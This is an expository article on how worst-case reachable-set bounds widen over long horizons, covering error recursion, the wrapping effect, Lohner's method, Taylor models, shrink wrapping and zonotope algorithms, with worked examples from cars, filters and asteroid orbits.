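# Growth of Worst-Case Uncertainty over Long Planning Horizons

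## What does a worst-case prediction say, and why does it weaken with time?

A worst-case prediction is a calculation of every state a moving system could reach over some period, given limits on what its designers don't know about it. Engineers use these predictions to prove machines safe: if none of the states is harmful, no harm can happen during that period. The subject belongs to control theory and to formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines instead of testing for them. The main difficulty is that the set of possible states usually grows the further ahead the calculation runs. Eventually it includes harmful states that the real machine would never enter, and the calculation, though still correct, can no longer prove the machine safe. Proposals to prove advanced AI systems safe face the same difficulty over years instead of seconds.

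### The basic terms, with a car as the example

The state of a system is the list of numbers that determines where it can go next. For a car on a road, position and velocity are enough. The dynamics are the rule that turns the present state into the next one. An input is something a controller chooses, such as braking. A disturbance is an influence the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind or, when the prediction is about someone else's car, the driver's decisions. The reachable set is the set of all states the system can be in at a given time, under any allowed starting state, inputs and disturbances. The horizon is the number of steps, or the length of time, that the prediction covers.

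Koschi and Althoff's *SPOT*, a software tool that predicts where other vehicles might go, starts from the limit that tyres place on how hard a car can accelerate, brake or swerve. If the limit is a, then after t seconds the car must be inside a circle of radius ½at², centred on the point it would have reached at constant velocity. Koschi and Althoff set a at 8 metres per second squared, which is about right for a good dry road. The radius is then 1 metre after half a second, 4 metres after one second and 36 metres after three. By then, a car that was doing 50 km/h might be anywhere between roughly 6 and 78 metres further on, and tyre grip alone would also allow it to be well off the road on either side. After six seconds the radius is 144 metres. *Looking into the Future*, an article in the Technical University of Munich's research magazine *Faszination Forschung*, says Althoff's driving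 software predicts three to six seconds ahead.

SPOT shrinks the circle by further assuming that the car won't reverse, leave the road, or exceed the speed limit by more than a set margin. This helps a lot along the lanes but less across them, because SPOT simplifies by allowing the car any sideways position in every lane it could legally use. The possible positions eventually fill the road, so Koschi and Althoff recommend the tool only for short horizons.

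Nobody can compute the exact reachable set for most systems of practical interest, so the tools compute an over-approximation, a set that is certain to contain the reachable set and may be larger. An over-approximation is enough to prove safety, because if it does not touch the unsafe states, no trajectory can enter them (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021, *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*). A bound or a model is sound if it leaves out nothing that can really happen. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, though. "The car will be somewhere in Europe" is a sound prediction for the next three seconds, but it is a vacuous bound, meaning one so wide that it rules out nothing of interest. Bounds that are less extreme can still be too wide to be practical. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) describes predictions that cover every possible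 manoeuvre as overly conservative, to the point where they limit what a vehicle can plan.

If the computed set touches the unsafe states, the system may be dangerous, or the set may simply be too big. Chen and Sankaranarayanan show this in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* with two versions of an automatic insulin pump. The analysis proves that the patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours with one version but cannot prove this for the other, so it remains unknown whether a patient's glucose could go that high.

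A probabilistic forecast assigns likelihoods to what might happen. It can remain informative long after a worst-case bound has become vacuous, because it gives strange behaviour little weight, whereas the bound has to cover it. However, it can miss rare events. Althoff and Magdici, in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, point out that a computed collision probability of zero does not imply that no collision is possible. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, ran a million random simulations of a small drone passing an obstacle over 100 time steps and found only seven collisions; a tester who stopped after ten thousand runs would most likely have seen none. Their reachable set computation revealed an overlap with the obstacle straight away. They take the overlap as certifying that a collision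 is possible, which is slightly too strong, since an over-approximation can overlap an obstacle that the drone never hits. The seven simulated crashes confirmed that a collision was possible, but a designer who had only the set would still have known not to call the plan safe.

### Four sources of growth

The first reason for the widening is the system's real sensitivity to its starting state. In some systems, nearby states move apart over time. A ball on top of a hill rolls left or right depending on a displacement too small to measure, while a ball in a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it starts. If a system behaves like the ball on the hill and its starting state is uncertain, the reachable set widens even when nothing disturbs the motion.

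Disturbances also accumulate. For linear systems, Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe each step of the calculation in two parts. The first moves the current set forward through the dynamics, and the second enlarges it by everything that one step's uncertainty could add. The next step starts from the enlarged set, so the dynamics keep stretching or shrinking the effect of every earlier disturbance for as long as the prediction runs. In the car example, nearly all the growth comes from accumulated disturbances, because the other driver can make a new choice at every moment.

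Model error also widens the prediction. No model matches its system exactly, so a sound prediction must allow at each step for the one-step error, the largest difference between what the model predicts for the next step and what happens. Leaving out this allowance gives a narrower set, but the proof then doesn't apply to the real system. Althoff and colleagues call the process of checking that the model covers all the real system's behaviour conformance checking. Althoff and Magdici note that removing an assumption about other drivers never makes their verification unsound, only more cautious, because the predicted set gets wider. SPOT automatically drops the assumption that a driver keeps to a rule once it detects that driver breaking it. Althoff and Magdici also compared their predictions with recorded traffic and found no vehicle that left its predicted region. That is good evidence for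 the model, but the recordings are a sample, and the prediction has to hold for every possible drive. The one-step error is much harder to bound for models that a neural network has learned from data.

The computation adds the rest, because a program stores each set in a manageable shape, such as a box, and carries any excess beyond the true set into the next step. *Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems* (2020) separates this excess into two parts for linear systems. The error in the part of the set that comes from the starting states does not depend on earlier time intervals, but the error in the part that comes from the inputs accumulates.

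Only this computational excess comes purely from the method. According to Althoff and colleagues, shorter time steps and a finer division of the starting set can in principle make it as small as one likes, given enough computing time. Sensitivity and disturbances are properties of the system and its surroundings. Model error comes from gaps in the engineer's knowledge, which more measurement can narrow but better set arithmetic cannot.

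Nath and colleagues saw this difference when they varied the size of the neural network that steers a vehicle along a planned path. Larger networks followed the path better, so the true reachable set shrank. But the computed set grew, because the software that bounds a network's output gives looser bounds for larger networks. Anyone comparing the controllers by computed set alone would have judged the better one more dangerous. With one large network, the computed set grew without limit even though the trajectories stayed bounded.

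In most cases the sources are harder to tell apart. Simulation gives some help, because the true reachable set lies between the spread of the simulated trajectories and the computed set. If the simulations nearly fill the computed set, little excess is left to remove, and a better algorithm will not make the proof succeed. If they fill only a small part of it, the rest may be excess or may include rare behaviour that the simulations missed.

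### The error recursion

A short inequality describes how these sources combine. Let f be the model's rule for one step, p(k) the predicted state after k steps, x(k) the real state, and e(k) the distance between them. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which one step of f can stretch the distance between two states, and ε is the most that disturbance and model error together can add to e(k) in one step.

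The prediction moves from p(k) to f(p(k)). The real system moves from x(k) to f(x(k)), plus a deviation of at most ε. The two images f(x(k)) and f(p(k)) are at most L·e(k) apart, by the definition of L, and the deviation adds at most ε on top. Hence

e(k+1) ≤ L·e(k) + ε.

Applying the inequality twice gives e(2) ≤ L²·e(0) + Lε + ε, and after k steps

e(k) ≤ Lᵏ·e(0) + ε·(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

The first term is the initial error multiplied by Lᵏ. The second is the sum of all the later errors, with the oldest multiplied by L the most times. When L ≠ 1, the bracket equals (Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1). The behavior over a long horizon depends almost entirely on whether L is above or below 1.

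If L is below 1, each step shrinks the errors carried over from earlier steps, so the influence of the starting error fades and the bound settles at ε/(1 − L). With L = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the bound settles at 0.5. If the error is at most 0.5 now, it will be at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5 at the next step, and the same holds at every later step. An invariant set is a set that the system never leaves once inside. For the system x(next) = 0.8x + w with |w| at most 0.1, the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 is an invariant set.

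If L is exactly 1, each step adds ε to the error bound without scaling the existing error, so the bound after k steps is e(0) + kε, which grows linearly with k. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), which deals with automated cars approaching places they cannot see into, uses this kind of model for hidden road users. The next position is the present one plus a move limited by the road user's top speed. A pedestrian who can manage 2 metres per second may be up to 6 metres away after three seconds and 12 after six. The circle in the car example grows faster, with the square of time, because unknown accelerations add up to an unknown velocity, which in turn adds up to an unknown position.

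If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially because each step multiplies every existing error by L. Starting from an exactly known state helps only briefly, since the first disturbance introduces an error that later steps multiply.

The recursion is itself an over-approximation. L is the worst stretching at any state and in any direction, but a real system may stretch errors in one place and shrink them in another. A value of L above 1 therefore makes this bound grow without limit, but does not prove that the real errors do.

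### A running example

The simplest system that shows the bad case has one number for its state:

x(next) = 1.2x + u + w, with |u| at most 1 and |w| at most 0.1.

Without any input or disturbance, x moves away from zero by 20 per cent per step. The controller chooses the input u, and w is an unpredictable disturbance. Suppose the controller knows the starting value exactly and fixes all its inputs in advance, which is called open-loop prediction. The inputs then shift the centre of the predicted interval without changing its width. With L = 1.2, ε = 0.1 and e(0) = 0, the formula above gives the interval's radius after k steps as 0.5 × (1.2ᵏ − 1), which is about 2.6 after 10 steps, 18.7 after 20 and 734 after 40.

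Better software could not narrow this interval, because none of its width comes from overestimation. The model is exact by assumption, an interval on a line can be stored without loss, and a disturbance of 0.1 at every step carries x to the edge. A controller that measured x and corrected its inputs along the way would keep the interval much narrower, but adding one would change the system being predicted.

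The obvious remedy is to reduce w by shielding the system better. Suppose a proof requires the radius to stay at or below 10. The table gives the longest horizon over which it does, both for this system and for an otherwise identical one with a factor of 1 instead of 1.2.

| Largest disturbance | Steps with factor 1.2 | Steps with factor 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 29 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 41 | 10,000 |
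| 0.0001 | 54 | 100,000 |

With a growth factor of 1, a disturbance ten times smaller makes the horizon ten times longer. With a factor of 1.2, each tenfold reduction in the disturbance adds only about 12.6 steps, because the error grows tenfold in ln 10 / ln 1.2 ≈ 12.6 steps. The horizon therefore grows with the logarithm of the precision. A proof over 32 steps, twice the original horizon, requires a disturbance 17 times smaller than 0.1, and a proof over 64 steps requires one about 5,800 times smaller.

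The factor L matters much more. A tenfold gain in precision adds just over three steps at L = 2 and about 231 steps at L = 1.01.

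## Why do the bounds on a stable system sometimes explode?

In the running example, the system itself caused all the growth. Computed bounds can also grow exponentially for a system whose real uncertainty stays the same size or shrinks. The mathematician Ramon Moore first observed this in 1965 while developing methods for computing guaranteed bounds on the solutions of differential equations.

Moore used interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval that is certain to contain it. Adding [1, 2] and [3, 5] gives [4, 7]. With several variables, the intervals form a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, describe how Moore's method moves this box forward in short time steps. For each step, the program finds a rough box that contains every solution throughout the step. It uses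 the rough box to bound the error of a Taylor expansion, then computes a tighter box for the end of the step, which becomes the starting box for the next one.

Solutions that start in a box usually end up filling a region of another shape, which may be tilted or curved. The program has to enclose that region in a new box, which also contains states the system cannot reach. This excess carries over into every later step, and each later box adds more, a buildup known as the wrapping effect.

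### A rotating square

Moore's standard example is a system of two variables that carries every point around a circle at constant speed. A square of possible starting states rotates without changing size, so the real uncertainty never grows.

Suppose the program takes steps of 45 degrees. After the first step the square stands on one corner, and Rump and Kashiwagi note in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic* that the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. The second step rotates this larger box, and the upright box around the result is √2 times as wide again. A full turn takes eight steps and multiplies the width by (√2)⁸ = 16, although the real square is back where it started.

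Shorter steps make this worse. A turn by an angle α of up to 90 degrees multiplies the width by cos α + sin α, a factor that also appears in Neumaier's (2002) analysis in *Taylor forms*. A full turn in n equal steps multiplies the width by (cos(2π/n) + sin(2π/n))ⁿ, which is about 366 for n = 100 and approaches e^(2π), about 535, as the steps get shorter. For a small angle in radians, cos α is almost 1 and sin α is almost α, so each step widens the box by a fraction of about α, and these fractions add up to about 2π over a full turn regardless of the number of steps. With very short steps, the box is about 10²⁷ times too wide after ten turns. Steps of exactly 90 degrees would avoid the growth because they leave the square upright, but few real systems allow such steps.

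Dividing the starting square into smaller squares and following each one separately works, but it requires a very large number of squares. For the boxes to be no wider than the original square after one turn, each smaller square has to start about 535 times narrower than the original. That takes about 287,000 squares, and every further turn multiplies the number by 287,000 again.

The growth also follows from the error recursion, because the Lipschitz constant L depends on how one measures distance. By straight-line distance, a rotation stretches nothing and L is 1. A box, however, records the largest difference in any single coordinate, and by that measure the same rotation has L = cos α + sin α. (The matrix measure, which plays the role of L in continuous time, depends on the choice of distance in the same way.)

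### A filter that settles while its bounds diverge

Revol (2023), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, gives an example from signal processing. A digital filter computes each output x from its two previous outputs and the three latest inputs u:

x(n) = 1.8·x(n−1) − 0.9·x(n−2) + 0.047·(u(n) + u(n−1) + u(n−2)).

All the inputs lie between 9.95 and 10.05, x(0) is 0, and x(1) lies between 1 and 1.1. In an ordinary simulation with random values from these ranges, the output rises to about 22, falls back and settles near 14. When Revol ran the same formula in interval arithmetic, the width of the output's interval grew from 0.1 at step 1 to 117 at step 10 and about 10³³ at step 100.

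The minus sign is to blame. Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so the widths w follow the rule

w(n) = 1.8·w(n−1) + 0.9·w(n−2) + 0.0141,

with a plus where the filter has a minus. In matrix form, the outputs follow a matrix A and the widths follow |A|, the matrix of the absolute values of A's entries. The spectral radius of a matrix, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is the factor by which repeated multiplication grows or shrinks a typical vector in the long run. It is 0.9487 for A and 2.208 for |A|. An old disturbance therefore loses about 5 per cent of its effect per step in the real filter, but more than doubles per step in the calculation.

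The true set of outputs is narrow. Adding up the filter's responses to each separate input shows that the set's width stays below 0.6, even if the inputs vary freely between their limits. Revol got even narrower bounds, around 1 per cent of the output in width, by running the filter four times, once for each combination of extreme starting value and extreme input. But those runs cover only constant inputs, and the number of such runs grows exponentially with the number of variables.

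Wrapping is closely related to the dependency problem, which arises because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as a separate variable. Neher and colleagues illustrate it with x/(1 + x) for x between 1 and 2. The true values lie between 1/2 and 2/3, but interval arithmetic gives 1/3 to 1, because it allows x to be 1 in the numerator and 2 in the denominator, or the reverse. The equivalent formula 1 − 1/(1 + x) contains x only once and gives the exact range. Neumaier classes wrapping as a special form of dependence that builds up over long chains of calculations. In the filter, x(n−1) and x(n−2) both depend on the same earlier outputs, but the interval calculation treats them as unrelated.

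For a system like this filter, a simple remedy is to take longer steps. The powers Aᵏ shrink towards zero as k grows, so for a large enough k the matrix |Aᵏ| has a spectral radius below 1. A program that computes only every kth output then gets bounds that converge. Revol found this fast and accurate in tests with 10 and 100 variables. She calls it an ad hoc solution because it requires the system to be linear and to follow the same known matrix at every step. The bounds get much worse if the matrix is uncertain. In her preliminary experiments, an uncertainty of about one part in a thousand in the matrix made the intervals several million times wider within five steps.

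### Tilting the box

Since much of the excess comes from putting tilted sets in upright boxes, later methods tilt the box. The parallelepiped method stores the set as a matrix multiplied by a box. A linear system turns one parallelepiped into another, so at each step the program can update the matrix without changing the box, and it only has to wrap the small new error. To add this error, the program converts it into the tilted coordinates by multiplying it by the inverse of the matrix.

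The parallelepiped method works well for rotations. It fails when the system shrinks distances much faster in one direction than in another. The parallelepiped then becomes as thin as a needle, the matrix that defines it becomes almost impossible to invert, and adding even a small error produces long spikes at the corners. According to Neher and colleagues, the method breaks down more often than not.

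Rudolf Lohner found a more robust method in the 1980s and built it into a program called AWA. Let Q be the matrix whose columns are the current axes of the box. The program multiplies Q by A to find where the edges of the box go, and sorts the resulting edges from longest to shortest. It keeps the direction of the longest edge as the first new axis and chooses the others at right angles to it and to each other. This is a QR factorisation, which writes a matrix as the product of an orthogonal matrix (the new axes) and an upper triangular matrix R. The program then encloses the set in a box along the new axes. The box is somewhat too large, but it never has the spikes of a needle-shaped parallelepiped, and because the matrix of its axes is orthogonal, it can be inverted by swapping its rows and columns.

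In the new coordinates, each step multiplies the box by the triangular matrix R. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, so taking the absolute value of every entry leaves the eigenvalues' magnitudes unchanged, and |R| has the same spectral radius as R. Taking absolute values therefore inflates the bounds much less here than it did in the filter calculation.

*A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods* (Nedialkov and Jackson, 2001) used this kind of eigenvalue argument to treat wrapping as a question of numerical stability instead of geometry. Let ρ be the spectral radius of A, and let c be the condition number of the matrix of A's eigenvectors, which is 1 if the eigenvectors are perpendicular and large if some are nearly parallel. In the paper's bound for Lohner's method, which Revol quotes, the starting width contributes at most c·ρⁿ times its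 original value after n steps. For a method that tilts the axes once and then keeps them fixed, Revol could only prove a factor of (c·ρ)ⁿ. With c = 10 and ρ = 0.9, the fixed-axes factor grows ninefold per step, while Lohner's starts at 10 and falls below 1 after 22 steps.

Lohner's method has performed well over long horizons. In a run reported by Neumaier, AWA followed a stable linear system with two variables from an exactly known state, so only errors in the calculation could widen the bounds. Their width stayed constant from about time 5 until time 1,000, at no more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. But in Revol's tests with 10 and 100 variables, her version of Lohner's method diverged after a few dozen steps. She suggests that the extra interval operations needed to change coordinates add overestimation. Another possible reason is that her printed formula factorises R·Q, whereas Lohner's method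 factorises A·Q. From the second step on, this gives different axes, and the matrix that multiplies the box is generally no longer triangular. If her program follows the printed formula, the tests are weak evidence against Lohner's method.

### Taylor models

Tilting the box does not help if the dynamics bend the true set into a crescent. Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an interval that bounds its error, can describe such sets. For example, when x is between −ln 2 and ln 2, the exponential function eˣ lies within 1 + x + x²/2 + [−0.112, 0.112]. Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino developed Taylor models into a practical method in the 1990s and implemented it in the program COSY Infinity, though Neumaier traces the idea back to around 1980.

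Neher and colleagues show how this works for the equations u′ = v and v′ = u², with u starting between 0.95 and 1.05 and v between −1.05 and −0.95. They write the starting values as 1 + a and −1 + b, where a and b lie between −0.05 and 0.05. After 0.1 time units, the Taylor model for u is

0.904667 + 1.01a + 0.1b, plus an interval from about −0.00005 to 0.00008.

The polynomial records how the final state depends on a and b, so it preserves the information about which values of u and v can occur together. The program applies ordinary interval arithmetic only to the tiny remainder interval. When Neher and colleagues ran both programs on these equations, AWA's boxes grew explosively and the program stopped at time 3.75, while COSY's curved sets still followed the solution closely at time 6.

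Berz claimed that Taylor models lead to a "practical elimination of the wrapping effect". Neumaier called the claim unfounded, since it rested on no theory and very few examples. He mainly objected that the remainder is still a box, which the program wraps at every step like any other box. Even if the remainder starts at the size of a rounding error, exponential growth soon makes it dominate the polynomial. In one of his examples, distances from an equilibrium double at each step in the real system, while the remainder interval grows tenfold.

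Neumaier accepted that Taylor models reduce the part of the wrapping that comes from bending. His objection is about the linear part. Tests on linear systems by Neher and colleagues support this objection, because Taylor models without further measures failed in all of them.

### Shrink wrapping

Berz and Makino also used a technique they called shrink wrapping. After a step, the program enlarges the polynomial's coefficients slightly, so that the polynomial alone covers everything it and the remainder covered together. It then sets the remainder to zero.

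Starting the next step from a larger set can give tighter bounds later. Bünger (2017), in *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited*, explains why with a small example. Take the polynomial x, with x between −1 and 1, and a remainder of ±0.1. Squaring this Taylor model gives x² plus a remainder of ±0.21, which ranges from −0.21 to 1.21. Shrink wrapping replaces the model with 1.1x before squaring, which covers the same interval from −1.1 to 1.1. Its square is 1.21x², which ranges from 0 to 1.21. The impossible negative values disappear because the error is now part of the polynomial, so the program treats both factors as the same number. Bünger adds that nobody has yet published a complete analysis of why shrink wrapping often works so well.

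Makino and Berz, in *Recent Advances in the Validated Integration of ODEs*, give a formula for the factor q by which the program multiplies the polynomial. They first rescale the problem so that the polynomial is close to the identity. Then

q = 1 + d / ((1 − (v − 1)·t)·(1 − s)),

where d is the size of the remainder, v is the number of variables, s bounds the rest of the polynomial and t bounds the derivatives of that rest. In their calculations for the asteroid 1997 XF11, d was typically 10⁻⁷ and both s and t were 10⁻⁴, so each application enlarged the set by only about one part in ten million.

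The rescaling uses the inverse of the polynomial's linear part, so it shares the parallelepiped method's weakness. Neumaier predicted that shrink wrapping would fail on systems that shrink distances at very different rates in different directions. Makino and Berz also list this inverse as a limitation, and they developed a second technique, preconditioning, to deal with it. Preconditioning writes the set as one Taylor model inside another. It moves only the outer model forward in time and puts that model in a form that is easy to handle, for instance by giving it perpendicular axes as in Lohner's method.

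Neher and colleagues compared all these methods on three linear systems, each with three variables. The first system only contracts, the second only rotates, and the third does both. Each run started with an uncertainty of ±0.001 in every variable and was meant to reach time 100. The table shows when a program stopped early, or how wide the final bounds were if it reached time 100.

| Method | Contraction | Rotation | Both |
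|---|---|---|---|
| Upright boxes | succeeded | stopped at 76.5 | stopped at 85.5 |
| Parallelepipeds | stopped at 52.6 | succeeded | stopped at 75.2 |
| Lohner's method | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |
| Taylor models alone | ±4 × 10²² | ±8 × 10³⁶ | ±9 × 10⁴³ |
| Taylor models with shrink wrapping | ±2 × 10¹¹¹ | succeeded | ±2 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
| Taylor models with perpendicular axes | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |

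None of the three systems is unstable, so every failure in the table comes from the method. Neumaier's prediction about shrink wrapping holds in both systems that contract. Only the two methods that keep their axes perpendicular succeeded on all three systems. There are other ways to avoid wrapping. For example, according to Kühn (1998), in *Rigorously computed orbits of dynamical systems without the wrapping effect*, storing the set as a zonotope with many generators can make the effect as small as one likes.

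### Following an asteroid

The best-known comparison of AWA and COSY uses an asteroid's orbit, and Neumaier reports two versions of it with different results. In the first, from Jens Hoefkens's dissertation, AWA could verify only one year of a simplified orbit with six variables. COSY was 10,000 times more accurate on the same problem but over 1,000 times slower. COSY also followed a more complicated model of the asteroid's motion for ten years with only moderate wrapping.

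For the second version, Makino tuned the settings and the form of the equations for both programs. COSY's overestimation per revolution was then about 1,000 times smaller than AWA's, but COSY took about 60 times as long to run. AWA could follow the asteroid for about three revolutions, and at that point COSY's bounds were still too narrow to see on a plot. The tuning greatly changed AWA's horizon and the gap in computing time, but COSY remained far more accurate.

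Ingo Eble later ran both programs on a simplified orbit of the asteroid 1997 XF11, and Bünger reports the results. The widths below are for the asteroid's first position coordinate, in units of the Earth-Sun distance. The starting width was 0.0000001.

| | AWA | COSY with perpendicular axes |
|---|---|---|
| Width after 2.75 years | 0.000046 | 0.000049 |
| Computing time | 3 seconds | 28 minutes |
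| Width after 5.5 years | 0.00089 | 0.00015 |
| Computing time | 5 seconds | 57 minutes |
| Horizon | failed after 7.4 years | reached 23 years |

Over 2.75 years, AWA was just as accurate as COSY and more than 500 times faster. Over 5.5 years, COSY's bounds were six times narrower, and beyond 7.4 years only COSY still produced bounds. COSY with shrink wrapping but without preconditioning did worse than either, reaching 2.75 years but not 5.5. The gain from Taylor models thus depends heavily on the horizon and on how carefully someone has tuned the competing program.

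### A flaw in the theorem

Bünger also found that the theorem behind shrink wrapping is false. Makino and Berz had claimed that multiplying the polynomial by q always gives a set that contains the old set and its remainder. Their proof assumed that multiplying a set by a factor above 1 moves its boundary outwards along every axis. This is true of a box centred on the origin, but not of every curved set.

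One of Bünger's counterexamples has two variables, x and y, each between −1 and 1. The polynomial sends (x, y) to (x, y + 0.1·(x² − y²)), and the remainder is ±0.005 in each direction. The polynomial leaves the corner (1, 1) fixed, so the set with the remainder added contains the point (0.995, 1.005). The formula gives q ≈ 1.0069, but the set enlarged by this factor reaches a height of only about 1.0046 where the horizontal coordinate is 0.995, so it misses the point. Bünger shows that such counterexamples exist however small the remainder and the nonlinear terms are.

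The gap in this example is tiny, but it makes the enlarged set unsound, so a safety proof cannot rely on it. Bünger warns that COSY and Eble's own program RIOT, which both use the original formula, may therefore produce incorrect results. The theorem had been in circulation since 2003.

His correction is to enlarge the polynomial's input instead of its output. The program lets the variables range over a box q times as large and then applies the polynomial. The new factor q depends on the derivatives over the enlarged box, whose size depends on q, so the program first estimates q and then checks that the estimate satisfies the conditions of the theorem. If the check fails, it falls back on a simpler enclosure.

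With the corrected method, Bünger's program computed a width of 0.000043 for the asteroid after 2.75 years and 0.00012 after 5.5 years. These are close to COSY's values, so the flaw probably made little practical difference to the asteroid results. However, agreement between two programs doesn't replace the missing proof.

### How small must the starting set be?

A theorem published by Eijgenraam in 1981 shows that wrapping does not impose a fixed limit on the horizon. As Neumaier summarises it, an algorithm similar to Lohner's can enclose all trajectories from a starting set over any chosen period, provided that the set is small enough for that period. The theorem assumes that the trajectories exist throughout the period and that the computer calculates exactly.

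For any given horizon, the theorem guarantees that a small enough starting set will work, but it does not guarantee that a single starting set will work for every horizon. In practice, the accuracy of the sensors often fixes the size of the starting set, so an engineer can't shrink it to suit the horizon.

The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but rounding errors put a lower limit on how small the uncertainty can be. Neumaier wanted the theorem extended to cover these errors, and one of his test problems shows how much they can widen the bounds. All orbits of the system are periodic, but some repeatedly pass close to an unstable equilibrium, where small errors grow quickly. Lohner ran AWA on it from exactly known starting points, so the only uncertainty came from the calculation. For an orbit that passes within about 0.004 of the equilibrium, the bounds stayed accurate to 0.01 for about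 20 periods. For one that passes within about 0.000015, that accuracy lasted roughly one period. Shortly before AWA stopped on this second orbit, its bounds for the first variable ran from −196 to 196, while the real value stays between about −2.1 and 2.1.

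## How much does a better set shape slow the growth?

Programs can also store sets in shapes other than boxes, tilted boxes and Taylor models. For linear systems whose rule never changes, the right shapes and bookkeeping stop the computational excess from building up. For nonlinear systems and loops that contain a neural network, better shapes only delay the growth, sometimes long enough to finish a proof.

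For a linear system x(next) = Ax + w, each step applies a linear map to the set, multiplying it by the matrix A, and then enlarges it by the disturbance through a Minkowski sum. The Minkowski sum X ⊕ W is the set of all sums x + w with x from X and w from W. For example, a square with sides of length 2 plus a disc of radius 1 gives a square with sides of length 4 and rounded corners. Some proofs also need intersections, for instance to cut a set along the line where a thermostat switches on.

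The table shows which results each shape can store exactly. The program has to enclose the others in a larger set, which causes wrapping.

| Shape | What the program stores | Linear map | Minkowski sum | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | two limits per variable | enclosed | exact | exact |
| Ellipsoid | a centre and a matrix | exact | enclosed | enclosed |
| Polytope | a list of flat faces or of corners | exact | exact | exact |
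| Zonotope | a centre and a list of vectors | exact | exact | enclosed |
| Support function | how far the set extends in a given direction | exact | exact | exact only with extra optimisation |
| Polynomial zonotope | a zonotope with added product terms | exact | exact | enclosed |

Boxes take the least computation but lose tightness whenever the system rotates or shears them. Ellipsoids stay tight under rotation but lose tightness each time a disturbance is added. For example, a horizontal and a vertical line segment of equal length are both flat ellipses, and their Minkowski sum is a square. The smallest ellipse that contains this square has 57 per cent more area.

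Polytopes are exact in all three columns, but describing them can take an enormous number of corners or faces. A cube in n dimensions has 2n faces and 2ⁿ corners, so a program that lists corners needs over a million for 20 variables. A program that lists faces needs only 40, but Minkowski sums can create a huge number of new ones.

A program can use support functions to avoid storing the whole shape. The support function h(X, d) is the furthest that the set X extends in direction d. It satisfies h(AX, d) = h(X, Aᵀd), where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, and h(X ⊕ W, d) = h(X, d) + h(W, d). Both formulas are exact, so the program can find how far the set extends in one direction after many steps without replacing the set with a larger, simpler one. If "unsafe" means an altitude below zero, one direction is enough. For a more complicated unsafe region, the program has to try many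 directions, and the set it reports extends too far in the directions between them. The program never carries this excess into later steps, so it affects only the final answer.

### One step with a zonotope

A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ, called generators. It contains every point c + a₁g₁ + … + aₚgₚ where each coefficient aᵢ lies between −1 and 1. Two generators in the plane give a parallelogram and three give a hexagon. A zonotope can describe complicated shapes compactly. In six dimensions, one with 60 generators takes 366 numbers to store but can have almost 11 million faces.

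To predict one step, the program multiplies the set's centre and every generator by A. It then adds the disturbance's centre to the set's centre and appends the disturbance's generators to the set's list. Neither operation enlarges the set beyond its true size.

Suppose the rotating square from the earlier example turns 45 degrees at each step, and each step also adds a disturbance of up to 0.1 in each coordinate. The square reaches 1 from its centre in each coordinate, so its generators are (1, 0) and (0, 1). After one step the list of generators is (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71), (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), and the set is an octagon. After a full turn of eight steps the list has 18 generators, and the set reaches 1.97 from its centre in each coordinate. The starting square contributes 1 of this and the eight disturbances contribute 0.97. With upright boxes, the reach after the same eight steps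 would be 19.6.

The list of generators gets longer with every step, however. With 12 state variables and a box of disturbances, the program appends 12 generators per step and has over 12,000 after 1,000 steps. It multiplies all of them by A at the next step, so the total work grows with the square of the horizon. Most programs therefore shorten the list when it exceeds a set maximum length.

A common rule takes the generators that are short or almost parallel to an axis and replaces them with the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the set they generate together. It picks these generators because boxing them loses the least precision. The box's half-width in each coordinate is the sum of the absolute values of these generators' entries in that coordinate.

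This is the same enclosure that caused the wrapping in Moore's method. If the program allows only two generators in the rotation example, it must box the whole set at every step, and the result is again 19.6. If it boxes everything only every third step, the starting square grows sixteenfold in three turns instead of one. Real programs do better because they keep the large generators and box only the small ones. But the next step tilts the new box, and a later reduction has to enclose it again, so allowing more generators slows the wrapping but doesn't stop it.

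### Keeping the disturbances apart

Girard, Le Guernic and Maler (2006), in *Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Inputs*, found a way to avoid this for linear systems that have the same matrix A and the same set of disturbances W at every step. The reachable set after k steps is

R(k) = AᵏX₀ ⊕ S(k), with S(k) = W ⊕ AW ⊕ … ⊕ Aᵏ⁻¹W,

where X₀ is the starting set and S(k) is the accumulated effect of the disturbances. The obvious program computes R(k+1) as A·R(k) ⊕ W. It multiplies the whole set by A each time, including any excess from earlier reductions.

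The algorithm keeps three sets instead:

- X, which starts as X₀. The program multiplies it by A at each step.
- V, which starts as W. The program also multiplies it by A at each step.
- S, which starts empty. At each step the program adds the current V to it.

X and V never get new generators, so the program never has to reduce them. S does grow, but the program never multiplies it by A, so it can simplify S without later steps tilting or stretching the excess. If it stores S as a box, it gets the smallest box that contains the true S, because the smallest box around a Minkowski sum is the sum of the smallest boxes around its parts. In the rotation example this gives exactly 1.97 after one turn. Running time grows in proportion to the number of steps. The calculation for Revol's filter that added up the responses to each separate input used the same idea.

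The algorithm removes only the excess over the true set, which still grows by 0.97 per turn in the rotation example because a disturbance can keep pushing outwards.

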